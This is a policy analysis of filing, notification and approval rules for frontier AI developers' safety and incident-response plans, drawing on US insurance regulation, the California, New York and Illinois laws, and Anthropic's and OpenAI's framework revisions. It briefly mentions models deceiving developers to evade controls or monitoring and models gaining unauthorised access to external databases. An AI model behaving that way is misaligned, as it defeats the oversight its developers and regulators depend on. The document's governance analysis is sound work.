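# Should AI developers file their incident-response and safety plans with a regulator, and should changes need approval?

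## Filing, notification and approval: what the terms mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most compute-intensive general AI models. Most US laws that regulate them set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. Statutes call such a document a "frontier AI framework". It usually contains or summarizes an incident-response plan, which is a written plan for detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from a serious incident.

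Legislators have started to require these documents by law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, covers nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, including the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All nine call for developers to have a framework and publish it, sometimes in redacted form. But a developer that has published its plan may have no duty to send it to anyone, there may be no agency responsible for judging it, and the developer may be free to rewrite it at any time. People disagree about whether governments should ask for more, and the debate is hard to follow when "file", "report" and "approve" are not clearly distinguished.

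### What an incident-response plan contains

The most settled model of incident response comes from cybersecurity. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the response into detecting, responding and recovering, with ongoing preparation that supports all three.

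An incident-response plan might cover the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The plan first has to cover how the company would detect the theft, for example through automated monitoring, a worried employee or a call from a regulator. Someone then assigns a severity level, which determines who responds and how quickly. Containment might mean closing accounts and isolating machines. If an intruder has tampered with the model, it might mean restoring an earlier saved version that the company trusts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists this kind of rollback among the tools worth building. The plan also has to name the authorities to notify and the deadlines for doing so, and describe the steps for restoring service and the exercises in which staff rehearse the response.

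In an emergency, the most important line in an incident-response policy may be the one on who has authority to act. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down technology, and note that senior leadership may keep the decision for critical services. For an AI company, that decision could mean taking a product away from millions of paying users at night and on incomplete evidence. *AI Security Priorities* describes current AI incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and recommends exercises to clarify who decides. CSIS notes that California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 would have required a "kill switch", but that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York would.

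Developers organise their incident-response plans and safety frameworks differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, summarises a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan in a section of two short pages. The summary covers detection channels, triage by severity, response teams and external reporting, but names no role with the power to take a model offline. Anthropic covers incident response in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists to satisfy California's law and other regulation. It also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, places incident-response readiness under "risk responsibility" and has a separate chapter on the rules for updating the framework.

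Nelson and colleagues separate the policy from the procedures below it, and from playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for particular scenarios. The effect of a filing rule depends on which of these documents it covers. If it covers only the policy, a developer could file a two-page summary and rewrite everything beneath it without changing anything the law covers. Covering every playbook would mean that the agency also receives minor updates, such as a new phone list each month.

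### Having a plan, filing it, and reporting an incident

A law can require a company to have a plan, to file it, or to report incidents, and it can impose any one of these duties without the others. A company can meet the duty to have a plan with a document that no outsider ever sees. Filing means sending the text to a government body, normally before anything has gone wrong. In an incident report, the company describes what happened, when, who was harmed, and what it has done since.

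Much of the existing AI law on incidents concerns reporting them. California's S.B. 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the statutory term for events such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a Future of Life Institute summary (2025). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes cutting the deadline to 24 hours, based on the rules for nuclear power plants, which must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours.

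None of these deadlines requires a company to file the plan itself. An agency that receives a report on day three but has never seen the plan can't easily tell whether the company is following it. Reporting is understandably confused with filing because every decent plan has a passage on reporting, but a promise to report is only part of the plan.

Some proposals go beyond plans that developers write themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests a "disaster resilience plan" that governments, companies and outside experts would draw up together and a government agency would hold. The plan would be for the state's use and would include powers and choke points. A developer's filing would be at most an input to it.

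### Rules for the first version

US insurance law has long had terms for these choices. States regulate insurers, and an insurer generally has to deal with the state's insurance department over the prices, or "rates", it charges. *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, defines the methods. A safety plan is more like a policy form, the wording of the contract itself, than like a price, and NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024) uses the same terms for forms.

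Translated to AI plans, the range runs from loosest to strictest like this:

| Rule | What the developer does | When the plan takes effect | Nearest insurance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal plan | Keeps it and shows it on request | At once | No file |
| Publication duty | Makes it public, with no duty to send it to an agency | At once | None |
| Notification | Sends it to an agency, which need not answer | At once | Informational filing; use and file |
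| File-and-use | Sends it before using it | On filing or after a short wait; the agency may object later | File and use |
| Deemed approval | Sends it and waits | When the agency accepts it, or when a time limit passes without objection | Prior approval with a "deemer" |
| Prior approval | Sends it and waits | Only when the agency accepts it | Prior approval |

The loosest rule is "no file", under which, NAIC explains, an insurer must still keep its records and produce them when the commissioner asks. Under a notification rule, the regulator may do little with the filing. Missouri takes an "informational filing" for commercial insurance within 10 days of use and neither reviews nor approves it. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Property and Casualty Rate/Rule Filing Procedures* (2017) states that the office only acknowledges receipt. "Use and file", where the insurer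 files the document after starting to use it, can give the regulator more power. Utah's commissioner has 90 days to disapprove.

The neighbouring rules blur at the edges. Florida's file-and-use option for most property insurance has a 90-day lead time, longer than the 30 days after which many states with prior approval treat silence as consent. What separates deemed approval from strict prior approval is who pays when the agency is slow. With no time limit, an understaffed agency freezes every plan on its desk. With a deemer, the same agency waves everything through, and the law has turned into file-and-use without anybody voting for that. (Pennsylvania softens this for most lines by letting the department extend its 30 days by another 30.)

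States choose among these methods partly according to whether buyers can look after themselves. Kentucky lets insurers use and file in a competitive market but requires prior approval in an uncompetitive one, and many states exempt large commercial buyers altogether. NCOIL (2026), a body of state legislators, followed the same logic in the model law it re-adopted in July. The law requires use and file for personal insurance and no filing for commercial insurance, on the ground that this is more competitive and less onerous. This reasoning applies poorly to AI incidents because the people a weak containment plan would hurt may never have bought anything from the developer, so competition for customers does little to protect them.

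### Rules for changes

A developer can change its plan after an agency has accepted it, so a regime also needs a rule for changes. Most regimes apply this rule only to a material modification, which is a change significant enough to trigger a legal duty.

Under the loosest version, changes take effect immediately and the developer, at most, tells someone afterwards. OpenAI's framework works this way. Material updates go to board-level bodies for oversight, and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. The strictest version requires approval first, so the old text stays in force until the agency accepts the new one. A middle version lets a change take effect immediately unless it weakens the plan, in which case the developer needs approval first.

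Insurance has rules similar to that middle one. Under "flex rating", an insurer needs approval only for price changes larger than a set percentage. In Connecticut, changes of up to 6% in personal insurance can take effect on the day of filing. California makes title insurers wait 30 days before using a new rate, but they can use a reduction sooner if it is publicly available.

Safety plans have no numerical measure comparable to a price, so it is harder to tell whether a change weakens them. Suppose a developer replaces a manager's sign-off on shutdown with an automatic trigger. Shutdown gets faster, but false alarms probably become more common, and after the third one somebody may raise the threshold. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether the change weakens the plan, and under the middle rule the developer decides first. Price changes can also be hard to judge, because a rate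 can be too low for the insurer to pay its claims, and Florida's regulator can order a new one for that reason. Another problem with thresholds is that a company can stay below them by splitting a large change into small ones. Kentucky prevents this for insurance prices by counting changes over any 12-month period, and a rule for safety plans would need some equivalent for a series of small edits that together remove most of a section's substance.

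The rule for a first filing can differ from the rule for later changes. The Alabama Administrative Code puts most commercial insurance under file and use, so a first filing needs no approval, but an overall rate increase of 10% or more needs prior approval. An AI law could do the reverse, requiring months of review before a plan first takes effect but only an email for each later edit. Describing a regime as "requiring approval" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether the first plan, later changes or both need it.

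### Whether the developer follows the plan, and whether the plan is any good

Approval also requires somebody to judge whether the plan is good enough, which is called an adequacy review. This differs from a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer does what its plan says.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken S.B. 53 when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's requirements to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and don't violate it. On his reading, the state can penalise a developer for departing from a good plan but not for faithfully following a poor one.

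Outside graders have tried adequacy review without any legal power. Among other things, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they have defined escalation procedures for incidents. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got 50%. The graders liked its commitments to share information with governments and restrict access to a model, but marked it down for aspirational wording such as "we plan for our response protocols to focus on" rapid remediation. An auditor could hardly ever find G42 in breach of that sentence. Penalizing developers for breaking their own plans, without reviewing what the plans contain, therefore gives cautious legal departments a reason to write vaguely.

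OpenAI assesses the adequacy of its own framework each year, and for the EU code, any finding of "non-adherence" leads to a remediation plan. Self-assessment is better than none, but it means the company judges both its own standard and its own conduct.

### The two errors

Every rule on this range trades one risk against another. The first is that a bad plan, or a change that weakens a good one, takes effect because nobody had the power or time to stop it. The second is that a good change waits for review while the company keeps using a plan it knows is worse.

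The second mistake is easy to underestimate. In 2012, when NIST wrote the previous edition of its guidance, responders usually finished with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to share lessons as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to end. They also dropped detailed procedures because the details change too often for a static document. Under Pennsylvania's timetable, a lesson from the first week of an incident could take two months to reach the official plan.

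A rough calculation helps to see what the choice turns on. Let *p* be the share of proposed changes that would weaken the plan, *q* the fraction of those that a reviewer would catch, *H* the expected harm from a weakening change that stays in force, and *D* the cost of delaying a sound one. Compared with no review at all, approval first is worth having when

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

For AI plans, all four values are guesses. *H* could be enormous, but only if an incident happens while the weakened plan is in force. *q* gets too little attention. If an agency has no staff who can tell a good containment procedure from a bad one, *q* is near zero, and requiring the agency's approval adds only delay and a false sense of security.

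Prior approval has a smaller advantage over file-and-use. An agency that can object afterwards may catch the same bad changes, so requiring approval first prevents only the harm that would occur before the agency objects. In insurance that harm is usually financial, and Florida can make a car insurer that charged an excessive rate return the excess premium. If a developer weakened its plan and the plan then failed during a theft of its model weights, the developer would have no comparable way to reverse the harm.

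## California, New York and Illinois: published frameworks and later explanations

Three US states have laws regulating frontier AI developers, and none requires developers to get an agency's approval before adopting or changing a safety plan. California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's S.B. 315 takes effect in stages between 2027 and 2028. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies publish their frameworks on their websites. State officials receive other documents, mostly incident reports and risk summaries.

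| Duty of a large developer | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Explain a material change | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Summarise risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, unless the office agrees otherwise | Every three months, or on another schedule |
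| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Why legislators moved towards publication

California first tried a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a very large model, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's Attorney General, who could also have requested the unredacted text. The protocol would not have needed government approval, but the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that fully followed its protocol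 could therefore still have been sued because the protocol was too weak.

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. A working group that Newsom convened then proposed a different approach, "trust but verify", in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he was rebuilding S.B. 53 around the group's recommendations. S.B. 53 passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, called it a "strategic shift" after the vetoed bill, which critics had found heavy-handed.

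*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing S.B. 53, makes the best case for the shift. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. S.B. 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design and disclose the safeguards because they hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check the claims. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

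A less flattering explanation comes from Winshell (2025), who reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the tech industry had weakened the law. Both explanations are probably true. Legislators also had a practical reason to choose publication, because the major developers were already publishing their frameworks. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that these companies had made this an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

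The evidence dilemma is a decent argument against requiring prior approval in 2025, if few officials could judge a plan then, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring filing. An office needs little expertise to receive unredacted plans, and its staff could gain expertise by reading them. California dropped the Attorney General's access to unredacted plans along with the stricter parts of S.B. 1047, and the case for "trust but verify" includes no reason for dropping that access.

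### What S.B. 53 requires on incidents

A large developer in California must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. The eighth, in full, is "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law gives no further detail on what an incident-response plan should include, and doesn't require the developer to name the person who may take a model offline, set a time limit for containment or rehearse the response. Some of the other nine subjects overlap with incident response, including security for unreleased model weights, internal governance, and the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company uses it internally.

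The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". This probably covers a framework that omits incident response, but it is hard to see how it would cover one that addresses it badly.

Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident-response plans are an obvious candidate for redaction, since an intruder could learn from a detailed one how the company detects intrusions. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But S.B. 53 gives no state office a routine right to see that text, so state officials normally see the same redacted version as the public.

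The developer also has to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The law does not separately require the developer to publish the review or its reasoning, so there is no public record of a review that ends in no change.

### Changes come first, explanations later

S.B. 53 lets a developer change its framework before publishing the change. Once a developer "makes a material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification on its website. It doesn't have to notify the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports, and no official has the power to object. A developer could drop a commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March, and still meet the deadline.

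It is less clear whether the developer would have met its other duties. For those 30 days, the website shows one text while staff follow another, and S.B. 53 has no rule on which binds the company. The developer would presumably argue that the new text does, since the 30 days would otherwise be pointless. The Attorney General could answer that a company misleads the public about its compliance if its website still shows a commitment it has abandoned. The law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. No court seems to have decided the point. If the developer had to send the state a dated copy on the day of the change, it would at least be clear when the old commitment ended, and the developer would not have to wait for approval.

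The law also doesn't define "material." One of the ten subjects is how the developer revisits and updates its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, so each company writes much of its own rule for changes. Unlike Kentucky's rules on insurance prices, the law doesn't count small changes together.

The main constraint on a developer that wants to weaken its plan is that it must justify the change publicly. The justification doesn't have to meet a minimum standard, so "our competitors do less" would be enough. But a developer that gives a false account of how it manages catastrophic risk breaks the ban on false statements, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. These rules may deter a developer from weakening its plan for an embarrassing reason, but they can't stop one that is willing to accept the embarrassment.

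The same rule has a considerable advantage after an incident. If a company learns on the first day that its containment procedure fails, it can replace the procedure that evening and explain the change later. Any rule on changes has to trade off two errors, and California has guarded almost entirely against one of them, delay.

### What the state receives instead

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as whether a model that helps with the company's own research could evade its controls. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates in writing. It is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers publish their frameworks, by contrast, but don't file them with the state.

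Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. These deadlines apply to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue.

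The law defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the term suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief who copies the weights and only stores them may not have caused a reportable incident. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deception is the only category that doesn't depend on harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

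So an agency may never hear about the near misses it would learn most from. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays well below $1 billion, the developer has to report such an intrusion only if it happens to fit the deception category. They conclude that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. In February 2026 the office had contact details on its website but still no official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The article also advised company lawyers to decide for themselves what "discover" means, since the law doesn't define it. The office has since gained some expertise, as someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works there.

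### Penalties and the first complaint

A large developer in California can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

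The Attorney General has to learn of a violation before suing. S.B. 53 doesn't require audits, and the law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. California relies heavily on employees to report violations. Staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. They can also complain anonymously inside the company, which must update them every month on its investigation. These employees would carry out an incident-response plan, so they would know early if the company had quietly stopped following it.

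The one prominent allegation of a breach of S.B. 53 so far came from a watchdog, the Midas Project, and concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with an ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think the model had. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other alleged breach of the law.

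OpenAI's reading may well be right, but enforcement is difficult when the company wrote the text, interprets it and can clarify it whenever it likes. If a regulator had already received the framework, it could have asked what the sentence meant before the release rather than after it, even without the power to approve the answer.

### New York before and after the amendment

New York's legislature passed a law much closer to S.B. 1047 and then replaced it before it took effect. The June 2025 version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Before deploying a frontier model, developers would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol and send copies to state officials. They would also have had to make unredacted versions available to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services (Mondaq, *New York Enacts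 RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The protocol had to be specific enough for a reader to determine readily whether the developer had followed it (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*), which would have made vague promises harder to write.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. In her signing statement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she presented the result as a "unified benchmark" with California. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) finds that both states use the same words for the duty to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. California's S.B. 53 has no equivalent of New York's specificity requirement.

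The amendment therefore changed what developers must send the state. Under the 2025 text, officials would have received the plan. According to the governor's list of filings under the amended act, reported in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, developers must send incident reports, quarterly risk assessments and a disclosure statement to DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. They only have to publish the framework on their websites. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. This leaves less room for delay than California's deadline, which starts on "discovering" the incident.

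The disclosure statement has the strictest legal consequence of any document in the New York law and almost no safety content. Under section 1428 of the New York General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives:

- the company's names and addresses;
- its owners, down to stakes of 5% if it is privately held or 50% if it is publicly traded;
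- three people whom officials can contact.

The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Operating without one can cost the developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs.

This is a bar on operating, but it works like a vehicle registration, because Section 1428 has no step at which the office accepts or rejects a statement and no grounds for refusing one. The fine would come to $365,000 over a full year, less than the maximum for a single failure to report an incident. However, the statement must include "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT might rely on that phrase to ask for the incident-response plan itself. A developer could fairly reply that the list of names, owners and contacts shows what the legislature had in mind.

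By the end of November 2026 the department had launched a portal and issued guidance but no formal regulations, although Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* confirms that the office has the power to make rules. The portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have to register by 1 January. Under the guidance, a 24-hour warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. The guidance also requires risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can use a different schedule if the office agrees, which is one of the few things in these laws that require a regulator's approval.

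New York may also end up with something like an adequacy review. Hochul has opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes those frameworks as "submitted by companies", though the duty in the act is to publish them. If the centre finds that a containment plan wouldn't work, DIGIT can ask the developer to fix it and mention the general problem in its annual public report, but it has no evident power to require a change. DIGIT is also very new, having announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026.

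### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies most of California's framework duties, including the ten subjects, the annual review and the 30 days for explaining a change. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement has the same contents as New York's, and developers likewise may not operate without one, but in Illinois they renew it every year. The framework becomes compulsory in January 2028. Incident reports go to both the agency and the Attorney General, and according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, that duty also starts in 2028.

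The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

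Auditors mainly judge compliance. They report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describe material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. They are not instructed to decide whether the developer's risk thresholds are sensible or whether its response to a theft of model weights would work. Akerman compares the law loosely to securities regulation, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves investors to judge the merits.

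The audit report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has designated and "empowered" senior staff to carry them out. If a framework names a head of incident response who in practice can't disable a model without a board vote, an auditor could report that this person lacks authority. That would be a judgement about whether the plan would work, and it may be the auditor's most useful finding on incident response.

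The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials don't automatically receive the full report, contrary to some summaries written for clients. Under the engrossed text, even the access they can request is subject to redactions. Oddly, this means that a private firm paid by the developer can read the whole incident-response plan, but the state's emergency managers can't.

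An annual audit also adds to the incentive to write vaguely, and S.B. 315 lets a developer replace a precise commitment with a looser one and explain the change later. Suppose a framework commits the company to isolating affected systems within two hours. An auditor would find a violation if the company missed that deadline, but not if it had already removed the commitment from the framework.

### Additions in late 2026

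California returned to outside assessment in September 2026 with two further laws, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405. S.B. 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess and certify developers who volunteered in exchange for some protection in court. An IVO could judge whether a plan is good enough, which no official does under S.B. 53. A.B. 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to create a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Neither proposal originally required developers to get a state agency's approval before using a plan. Wiener had predicted in February that the third-party audits of S.B. 1047 might return to California, though he expected this under the next governor.

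New York legislators have proposed a second RAISE Act before the first has taken effect. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. It would require annual outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and certification of filings by a senior officer. It would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue.

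Daily fines would make it more expensive for a company to breach its framework, but they would not deter it from amending the framework if that costs even less. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that Hochul is also considering a requirement for kill switches, emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down a model that is out of control. A developer could not remove that part of its incident response by editing its framework, because the state would require it.

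## How AI developers have changed their own safety plans

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund that the research group GovAI published. For most of that time, no US law governed when developers could rewrite these documents. California now requires them to explain a change within 30 days of making it. Developers' revisions so far give some idea of how often a regulator would have to review changes and how many would weaken a plan.

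### Revisions since 2023

Anthropic has kept a more detailed record of its changes than OpenAI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a change log of nine versions, the latest from July 2026. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023 and replaced it 16 months later. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements for safeguards, while Fortune (2025) reported what the company had loosened. In the table, a change is "stronger" if it commits the developer to more caution or scrutiny, and "weaker" if it commits the developer to less.

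| Date | Plan | Change | Mark and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Stronger: covers another risk |
| | | Allows six months between full evaluations, up from three | Weaker: a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stronger: covers another risk |
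| | | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker: less is fixed beforehand |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Allows release of "high risk" models with safeguards | Weaker: the old limit was "medium" |
| | | Moves persuasion risks to the terms of service | Weaker: the framework no longer covers them |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from the threats its security must stop | Weaker: a lower security standard |
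| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Weaker: removes a limit on development |
| | | Requires a public Risk Report every three to six months | Stronger: more scrutiny |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research | Neutral: mostly wording |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets the company's oversight trust request outside reviews | Stronger: more scrutiny |
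| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Neutral: no clear direction |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Explains existing practices in terms of new legal duties | Neutral: mostly restates them |
| 8 Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Guarantees full Risk Reports to 200 staff, no longer to all with regular clearance | Weaker: fewer people can object |
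| | | Requires public notice of redactions | Stronger: more scrutiny |
| 18 Aug 2026 | OpenAI, announcement | Expands monitoring and sets a time limit for pausing | Stronger: faster containment |
| 18 Nov 2026 | OpenAI, announcement | Describes frontier training without live internet access | Stronger: tighter containment |

Seven of these 17 changes weaken a plan and seven strengthen it, though a different selection would shift the totals. If 7 in 17 were the true share of weakening changes, the rough test given earlier would favor prior approval only if *q* × *H* > 1.4 × *D*, meaning that the chance of catching a bad change, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds about 1.4 times the harm from delaying a good one. The share of bad changes is therefore not enough by itself to decide whether changes should need approval.

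Anthropic has also started revising its policy more often. Thirteen months passed between its first version and its second, but in 2026 it issued five versions in 134 days, 27 to 43 days apart. An agency that took the full 60 days available to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator would still have been reviewing each of the first four 2026 versions when the next one arrived.

Two of the weaker changes came when the old rule had become inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. The company said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, in the same month that it first put those protections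 into effect. It argued that users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than an insider was to steal the model. That is plausible, but the company was redefining the standard just as it had to meet it.

A company's own change log can also omit important changes. Williams and Freund note that the second version of Anthropic's safety plan broadened an exception to its commitments. The original exception covered an "extreme emergency", but the new one might let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. The log describes that version's most notable changes under 11 headings and doesn't mention the exception. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons with some versions, but its update page lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest revisions. A regulator would therefore need the full text of both the old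 and new versions to be sure of seeing the most important changes.

These records cover two of twelve companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks and may revise them at a different pace. The playbooks staff use in an incident are mostly private and probably change more often than the public frameworks.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0. The company's board and chief executive approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relayed a TIME report.

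The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections remain a firm commitment. The old policy would have required protection against states stealing model weights at a higher level of capability, and the new policy makes this a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations: when it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, and when all its relevant competitors have stronger safety measures than it does. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, so neither commitment applies to ordinary releases.

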